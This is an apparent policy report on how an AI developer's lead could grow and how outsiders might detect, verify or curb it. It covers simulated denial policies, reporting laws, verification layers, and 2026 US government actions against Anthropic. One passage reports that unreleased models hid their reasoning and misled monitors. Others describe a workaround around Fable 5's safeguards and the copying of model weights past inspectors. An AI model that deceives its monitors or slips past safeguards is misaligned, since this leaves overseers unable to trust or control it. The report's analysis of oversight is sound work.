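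In Sytsma's flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and λ<sub>h</sub> is −0.2. The left side of the inequality is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the right side is −0.2 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = 0.02. The left side is larger, so the gaps widen.

Suppose the hardware gap is 1. Learning from use adds 0.9 a year to the technology gap, and copying removes a fifth of that gap each year, so the technology gap settles at 4.5. The income gap is the sum of the two, 5.5. Reinvestment adds a tenth of this, 0.55, to the hardware gap each year, while the follower's own building removes only 0.2. The hardware gap therefore grows by 0.35, and the next round starts with a larger hardware gap.

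These values are near the top of the ranges for β and μ. With β at 0.5 and μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.03, so the follower catches up.

### Applying a denial policy to the equations

Sytsma tests two policies that a follower might adopt. One of them, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies and infrastructure it needs to expand. The medium form cuts β and μ by 20%, lowers λ<sub>x</sub> by 0.04 and λ<sub>h</sub> by 0.02, and makes hardware shortages limit deployment more. The strong form makes each of these changes 50% larger.

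The table applies these changes to the flywheel example when hardware is scarce. The margin is the left side of the condition minus the right side, and the gaps keep widening as long as the margin is positive.

| Policy | β | μ | λ<sub>x</sub> | λ<sub>h</sub> | βμ | λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.0900 | 0.0200 | 0.0700 |
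| Medium denial | 0.72 | 0.08 | −0.24 | −0.22 | 0.0576 | 0.0336 | 0.0240 |
| Strong denial | 0.63 | 0.07 | −0.26 | −0.23 | 0.0441 | 0.0416 | 0.0025 |

In this example, the gaps keep growing even under strong denial, but their growth slows almost to a stop. Solving the equations for technology and hardware gives the time each gap, measured as a logarithm, eventually takes to double. This is about 4.5 years with no policy, 13 years with medium denial, and 118 years with strong denial. A follower might consider slowing the growth that much a success.

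The other policy, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and limits on platform access to try to stop the leader's AI from spreading to other countries. Its medium form cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λ<sub>z</sub> by 0.02. Neither ρ nor λ<sub>z</sub> appears in the condition for scarce hardware, so only the cut in β affects it, lowering the margin from 0.070 to 0.061.

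When λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, the technology gap grows even if the leader learns nothing from using its AI and reinvests none of its income. The right side of the scarce-hardware condition is then negative, so any amount of learning and reinvestment exceeds it. Cutting β and μ can slow the leader but can't close the gap.

To stop the explosion, the policy would have to make λ<sub>x</sub> negative, but even strong denial lowers it by only 0.06. That would reduce a fairly typical positive value in the simulations from 0.25 to 0.19, so the technology gap, left to itself, would double every 3.6 years instead of every 2.8. If the positive values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, strong denial would turn only 12% of them negative. Medium denial would turn 8% negative, and weak denial, which makes half the medium changes, 4%.

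### What late intervention achieved

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with different values from the ranges above. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years while the gap was still widening. If the two started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio in 20 years. Runs with an intelligence explosion typically took about 10 years to reach it, though some took only three. Runs without one typically took about 14.5 years.

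For each run that reached a 100-fold gap, Sytsma went back to the moment when the leader's income first passed five times the follower's. The follower adopted one of the policies at that point and kept it for the rest of the 20 years. The policy counted as a success if the gap no longer reached 100-fold by year 20.

| Policy | Strength | Success with an intelligence explosion | Success without one |
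|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The three versions of denial could turn 4%, 8% and 12% of positive λ<sub>x</sub> values negative, and their success rates during an intelligence explosion were close to those percentages. This suggests that denial mostly worked where the explosion was weak to begin with, although the match is probably partly a coincidence, because the runs that reached a 100-fold gap are not an even sample of those values. When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Containment delayed it by a tenth of a year at most.

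Without an explosion, denial was much more effective. When it failed, the average delay ranged from 2.6 years in the weak form to 6.9 years in the strong one. Some of its successes may only be delays that pushed the 100-fold gap past year 20. A run that would have reached that gap after 14.5 years needs a delay of just 5.5 years to count as a success. But such delays can't explain most of the result, because strong denial kept the final gap below 50-fold in 85.5% of cases.

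A follower might still be unhappy with such a success, because a thirtieth of the leader's income is better than a hundredth but far from restoring a balance of power. The experiment mainly measures whether a follower can slow the growth of a lead, and doesn't show how often the follower caught up.

Sytsma also varied when the follower acted, and concludes that timing matters more than force. In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, but the success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. Sytsma warns that a policy that works when the leader is twice as rich as the follower may fail when the leader is five or ten times as rich.

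The flywheel example shows why an early start helps. Suppose that medium denial has slowed the income gap's growth, so that its logarithm doubles every 13 years. A twofold gap would take about 34 years to become 100-fold, a fivefold gap 19 years, and a tenfold gap 13. The policy is the same in each case, but a follower that starts late is already closer to the 100-fold gap.

However, force can also matter a great deal. Without an explosion, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial at a fivefold gap. Sytsma also found that, in these runs, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, while weak and medium denial did worse with delay. "Timing outweighs force" therefore better describes the runs with an explosion, where no version of either policy worked well at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, a follower that has missed its first opportunity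 may still do well if it can act forcefully enough.

### How far to trust the numbers

The results for runs without an intelligence explosion come from a small sample. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 involved an explosion, 80 were due to reinvestment in hardware, and 2 were due to the development flywheel alone. The 92.8% success rate for strong denial therefore reflects about six failures in roughly 80 runs. With so few runs, the model's true rate could be anywhere between about 85% and 97%. Even the low end of that range is far above the 11.5% for runs with an explosion, so the small sample does not explain the difference between the two groups.

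A more serious problem is how often the simulations assume an explosion. Sytsma chose λ<sub>x</sub> at random from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62% of the draws were positive. Sytsma made the range wide because so little is known. It doesn't represent anyone's estimate of how likely an explosion is, and Sytsma says that the results are not forecasts.

The assumption strongly affects the headline result. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who put the chance of an explosion at 10% and accepted the rest of the model would expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time rather than half the time.

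The top of the range is also partly a guess. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. At first, only the leader would get the extra progress, which is three times the current rate. Sytsma also assumes that half of this software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. The product (0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4) is 0.53, which the report rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the gain survived copying, the top of the range would be 0.21, and strong denial would turn about 29% of the positive values negative instead of 12%. The work by Davidson and colleagues makes a positive λ<sub>x</sub> more believable, but it doesn't show how much of the leader's gain survives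 copying.

The effects of the policies are assumptions too. Sytsma chose figures, such as a 20% cut in reinvestment, to represent policies of different strengths, and did not take them from measurements of real chip restrictions. The simulations therefore show what would follow if a policy had these effects, but they can't show whether a government could achieve them. A later section covers how well actual chip controls have worked.

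It is also unclear who could carry out such a policy. In the experiment, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can still restrict the leader's chips and supplies, at no cost to itself and without retaliation. This might be realistic if the follower or one of its allies controls something the leader can't replace. Otherwise, by the time the gap is large enough to trigger the policy, the follower may no longer be able to enforce it.

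The model has only two blocs, and it leaves out alliances, war and the responses of courts and other institutions. Some of these omissions probably make late intervention look weaker than it is. Several followers might pool their resources, and by Davidson's reasoning a large enough trading bloc could outgrow the leader. Even a poor rival might have other ways to stop a leader if it had nuclear weapons. But a leader could also use its wealth to divide or threaten its opponents, which would make late intervention harder.

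The equations are also simpler than real economies. Sytsma notes that a follower might copy more intensively as it fell further behind, in which case the gap would eventually stop growing, though it could still be very large. The model assumes that AI can do any work people can do and stays under its operators' control. Sytsma also considers a version in which AI is only a partial substitute for people. A decisive economic advantage is still possible in that version, but would probably take a different amount of time to develop.

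The distinction between the two kinds of lead probably holds despite many of these problems, because it doesn't depend much on the exact figures. When a lead grows through spending and use, the feedback loop has several links, and an outsider can weaken any of them. The loop has fewer links when the lead grows because AI improves AI, and restricting the leader's markets hardly affects them.

The two may look alike when action is most useful. In one set of examples, Sytsma gave every leader the same six-month head start, and all the leads followed the same path while it lasted. Afterwards, one exploded, one grew through the flywheel, one persisted without growing much, and one disappeared. Sytsma therefore recommends watching how fast the use of AI spreads, how much the leader invests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use, as well as how capable its best model is.

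## How outsiders find out what the leader has

To act early, outsiders need to know early what the leader has. They can see some of the hardware investment that Sytsma recommends watching, because data centres are large buildings. The use of AI, and the improvement that comes from it, are much harder to follow when a developer keeps its best models for its own staff.

### Models that stay inside the company

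People outside a leading AI company have mostly judged it by its products. But a company can benefit from a model without selling it. If the model helps build the next one, the company gets ahead while competitors have nothing to study or copy.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. According to the article, the models were difficult and sometimes impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

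OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In their replies, neither company disputed the gap between internal and public models.

The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But there is some public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders could infer from the proof that a very strong model existed, but not how many copies Anthropic was running or what else they were doing.

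Anthropic's own description of its unreleased models, from August 2026, was milder. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's risk report described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one between two earlier models that year. The models may have improved a great deal between August and November, or the employees and the company may judge them differently, and outsiders have no way to tell which.

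Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in capability. So even an honest developer may not be able to tell how far ahead it is.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) was an early study of internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company. It predicted that developers would use their most advanced systems internally first, and it found almost no rules on such use. It also warned that a company could gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing. Three American states have since passed laws that cover part of the problem.

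### Buildings, power and chips

Training a leading model leaves physical traces. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Satellites can photograph a site like that, and the companies that supply its electricity and equipment know what they delivered.

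Such evidence is better at showing how much computing power the leader has than what its AI can do. A data centre might be training a new model, serving customers, or running thousands of AI systems that do research. Its power use can help distinguish training from everyday use, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers power use too coarse a measure to show whether a particular kind of training is taking place.

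Outsiders who know exactly how many chips a developer has can still underestimate what it can do with them. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A developer that kept one year of such improvements secret could do with 10,000 chips what outsiders would expect to take between 30,000 and 600,000.

Chip sales records help outsiders estimate how much hardware a developer has, and governments also need them to deny chips to a rival. But the records don't show what the buyer does with the chips, and they may leave out smuggled chips. A company can also forge the documents that financial auditors check, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether its reported spending is plausible as well. For example, an AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations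 would deserve a closer look.

A determined developer could also put a data centre underground or underwater, or divide its training among many small sites. But hiding a site usually involves more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

Outsiders could instead look for the effects of a powerful AI, such as unusual scientific or military progress. Baker and colleagues warn that these effects may not be evident until the AI has caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. The delay could be longer if the developer uses the AI mainly for its own research.

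Intelligence agencies can look inside an institution without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. Countries with weak agencies could rely on findings from a country with stronger ones, but this is little help if that country holds the lead. Rivals that can't see a lead clearly will find it harder to deter its use.

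### Employees who talk

Large AI projects are difficult to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% if 287 people knew and about 18% if 20 did.

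A developer that automates its research could move from the first situation towards the second. Some people would probably remain, such as executives and data centre maintenance workers, but the company could choose them carefully and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues mention that regulators could require AI systems working as engineers to report violations. The company would then have to remove this reporting behaviour before breaking the rules, and the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

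The law also protects only some disclosures. California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), forbids leading developers to silence or punish employees who report a danger to the authorities, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Other whistleblower laws may protect their colleagues. However, being far ahead is not a violation or, by itself, a specific danger, so an engineer who knew only that the company had a two-year lead might not be protected for reporting it.

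Some employees speak publicly anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that after the Axios article in November, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. Such warnings can prompt an investigation, but they rarely contain enough detail to replace one.

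### What developers have to report

Companies already publish a good deal about their models. Anthropic's August risk report ran to 186 pages, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But a company that reports voluntarily can decide what to include and when to stop. The table compares the main legal duties with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026.

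| Rule | What developers report | How fast they report | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework and a report on each released model, to the public; critical safety incidents, to the state | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The framework must cover it; the state receives confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
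| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same kinds of framework, model report and incident report | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | The framework must cover it; incident reports must say whether it was involved |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Framework, model reports and incidents, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger; redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it | The state receives confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
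| European Union, AI Act | Models above a compute threshold, risk evaluations and serious incidents, to regulators | Notice of a model within two weeks of reaching the threshold; serious incidents without undue delay | Largely excludes purely internal processes |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Auditors' findings, to a committee of the company's own board | No date for completing an audit | Controls apply during training as well as deployment |

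SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, defined as making it available to a third party. A model like Anthropic's Model 2 therefore needs no public report as long as only the company uses it. The company must still send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so one state office may know about a risk that the public and other governments do not. That office still may not learn how far ahead the company is, because the summaries are about risk.

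SB 53 also has gaps where a company works closely with the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the companies subject to the law's main duties, since those apply only above $500 million in annual revenue.

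New York's law is similar to California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' frameworks and model reports as identical. The main difference for outsiders is the deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

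Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Auditors must be independent and have experience with the safety of leading models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. They will check whether a company has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits test companies against their own standards, so a company with weak standards could pass. The public will see only a summary and a redacted report. Starting in 2029, the state must also publish yearly anonymised summaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

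Under Europe's AI Act, disclosures go to regulators rather than the public, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) highlights as a difference from California. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first incident reports, depending on the harm. The Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a model used only to help build the company's next product.

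The Accord covers training, so it could reach internal models that the European rules miss. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies' minimum internal standards are due a month later, so the auditors may start work with few standards to audit against. The agreement does not name a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to *US AI accord* (Business Standard). *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that the heads of several other technology companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

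President Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors report to the company's board, so outsiders will learn their findings only if someone chooses to publish them. The government also reviews some models before release under a separate voluntary framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework's text.

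### When notice comes late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

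The American deadlines probably would not have helped. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A minor breach of a foreign database would not seem to meet any of these tests. Even if it did, the developer would report it to a Californian office, which may pass the report to other American authorities but has no duty to inform Australia.

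The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines are also less strict than they look. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may have longer to report it. Developers file no incident reports about a model that stays within its limits, however capable it is.

### Checking a developer's claims

Audits and reports still depend heavily on what a company chooses to reveal. Baker and colleagues examine how rival states that don't trust each other could check each other's claims directly. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared uses of those chips comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses or hidden data centres. The study describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own.

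| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips keep signed records of what they compute | Skilled attackers may defeat the features |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
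| Whistleblower programmes | Inspectors meet staff regularly and protect or reward those who report violations | A violator can use a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Chips could provide the most precise evidence, such as a signed certificate of which code and data produced a model. But chip security has a poor record. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student working on a laptop, broke an Intel security component with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after they have made the chip, so inspectors might have to insist on replacements. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million chips would cost $120 billion.

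Sensors would avoid this expense because inspectors could add them to existing data centres. Inspectors would use them to estimate how much computing a site had done, then check whether the declared work accounted for it. If a site had 100,000 chips and the estimate was accurate to within 5%, the developer could secretly use up to 5,000 chips without creating a clear discrepancy. That might not matter at first, but it would matter more each year as better algorithms increased what 5,000 chips could do.

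Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make all six layers work. For now, determined violators could probably get around the three layers that rely on hardware. The necessary research has received little money, with one of the main approaches attracting $4.1 million in grants in 2024. The three layers that rely on people are available sooner, but automation may weaken them.

AI auditors might help, since inspectors could erase an auditor's memory of trade secrets after each visit. But an outsider that is far behind might have to choose between using a weaker AI auditor and trusting one the leader built.

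Most of these methods also need the leader's cooperation. Under an arms-control agreement, other countries can treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of cheating, but a leader with no such agreement can refuse without breaking any rule. Barnett therefore wants governments to establish access in advance, including mandatory reports on capabilities and hardware and possibly inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, as they are at American nuclear plants.

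### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

If a government orders a leader to delete a dangerous model, inspectors can watch the staff erase a file, but this proves only that one copy is gone.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because uranium removed from a factory may show up as a shortfall when they compare the stock with the records. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so nothing is missing. The weights of a top openly published model are about one terabyte and would take around 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

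Inspectors who arrived after training would also need to trace every legitimate copy made during training, including any intermediate version nearly as capable as the finished model.

Tamper-proof records kept from the start of training would help, but Barnett doubts they would be enough. Someone might recover the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers secret data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outside thief because it controls the building and the machines. A verification system designed to stop theft might therefore fail against the developer.

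This also means that a leader that obeys the order may be unable to convince its rivals that it has deleted every copy, and they may keep their own dangerous models in case it has not.

Barnett argues that once a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, outsiders should at least monitor how it uses its chips and conduct surveillance to prevent the weights from leaving. Either measure could begin too late, after someone has secretly copied the weights. Inspectors who could account for the large data centres might still prevent a leader from secretly running the model on a large scale. To rule out smaller dangerous uses, they would have to monitor even small clusters.

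## Government orders, break-ups and takeovers

An AI developer's own government usually has wider legal powers over it than any other outsider. It can order the company to stop a service, refuse to buy from it, break it up, or take it over. In 2026 the United States did the first two to Anthropic. No government has yet broken up or nationalised a leading AI developer, so the evidence on those measures comes from other industries.

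### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and the government learned of their report.

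On Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic. A source close to the company, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said the officials gave no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models kept running.

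The government and the company give different accounts of what happened. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and that on the day of the calls the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark repeated in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

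The administration and Anthropic also disagree about how dangerous the problem was. Administration officials said the workaround gave access to the more powerful version's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had found some software flaws and, in one case, had written code to exploit a flaw. Several weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them, and every model it tried could write the same code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so the public evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests.

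On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

According to DW, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocked more harmless requests too. It promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing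 them. The government had therefore gained some influence over future models through an order about one workaround.

### Was the order lawful?

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners. Commerce gave two grounds, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

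Mayer Brown doubts that either ground fits well. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated online access to a model as an export. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers but not the model, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had decided that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think Commerce lacks it. Finally, the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog mentions another defence, that the regulations exempt software already widely available.

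A court might have upheld the order anyway. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that American judges give the government considerable leeway on national security. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), but the government lifted the order a week later.

In a dispute like this, delay helps whoever can act without a court's permission. The government stopped the service in an evening, and even an illegal order could have forced Anthropic to make concessions before a judge ruled. Delay helps the company when a government must win in court before it can act, as it must to break up a monopoly.

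The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The Atlantic Council proposes that before suspending a public model, the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless there was new evidence. These limits would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. But they might also let a company with an AI lead wait out the 30 days, because new evidence of harm would be hard to find once the public had stopped using the model.

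### What the shutdown left untouched

The June case shows that a government can stop a public AI service within hours. Anthropic could cut everyone off at once because customers reached Fable 5 through services that the company and its cloud partners controlled. It could not have done so if people had already downloaded the weights.

But the order did little to reduce Anthropic's lead. It ended one use of the model, while Anthropic kept the weights, its chips and its research staff, and could go on training new models. In *The Once And Future Fable #4*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that a more capable version of Mythos had emerged from training before the ban ended. He thinks the shutdown probably sped up development slightly by freeing resources. The ban on foreign employees may have slowed it, since they lost the company's best tools for two weeks.

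We also can't learn much from this case about what happens when a developer resists. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, and it has long said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. A company that refused would take a serious risk, because wilfully breaking American export law can lead to up to 20 years in prison. The government could also turn to the company's cloud and electricity providers. Even if AI did nearly all the company's work, the police could still arrest its human executives, at least while the police did not depend on that company's AI.

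The timing was also favourable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old, so few businesses relied on them and customers could go back to the older models. Even so, Mowshowitz notes that the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos. Organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were among the first to receive exemptions from the government. If hospitals, banks and ministries had used the models for several years, officials would have been much slower to order a shutdown.

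### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

A government that depends less on a company can stop buying from it. Anthropic already had a contract with the Pentagon, which demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that they would exclude Anthropic, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them on Pentagon work. Hegseth had declared the matter urgent, yet the removal could take six months, which suggests that an institution quickly comes to depend on a model.

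The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of them in two courts, with opposite results. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge threw out one designation because the statute requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a supplier that openly enforces its contract does not fit that description. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

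On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

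One victory was enough for the government to keep the Pentagon's ban in force, although the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from other federal agencies. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

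Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. But it still released two leading models three months after losing the Pentagon as a customer. A company that can sell to the rest of the world, or that mostly uses its AI for its own research, can survive the loss of one large customer.

The dispute also makes it harder to treat government power as a check on AI power. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what the state could do with AI. People who think an elected government should decide how its army uses a product will see this as democratic control of a private company. Those who worry most about AI-enabled surveillance or armies without human soldiers will see it as the government using a legal power to weaken one of the few outside limits on itself. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government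 could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

### Is pre-release review a licence?

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The executive order described this as voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared OpenAI to launch the models broadly.

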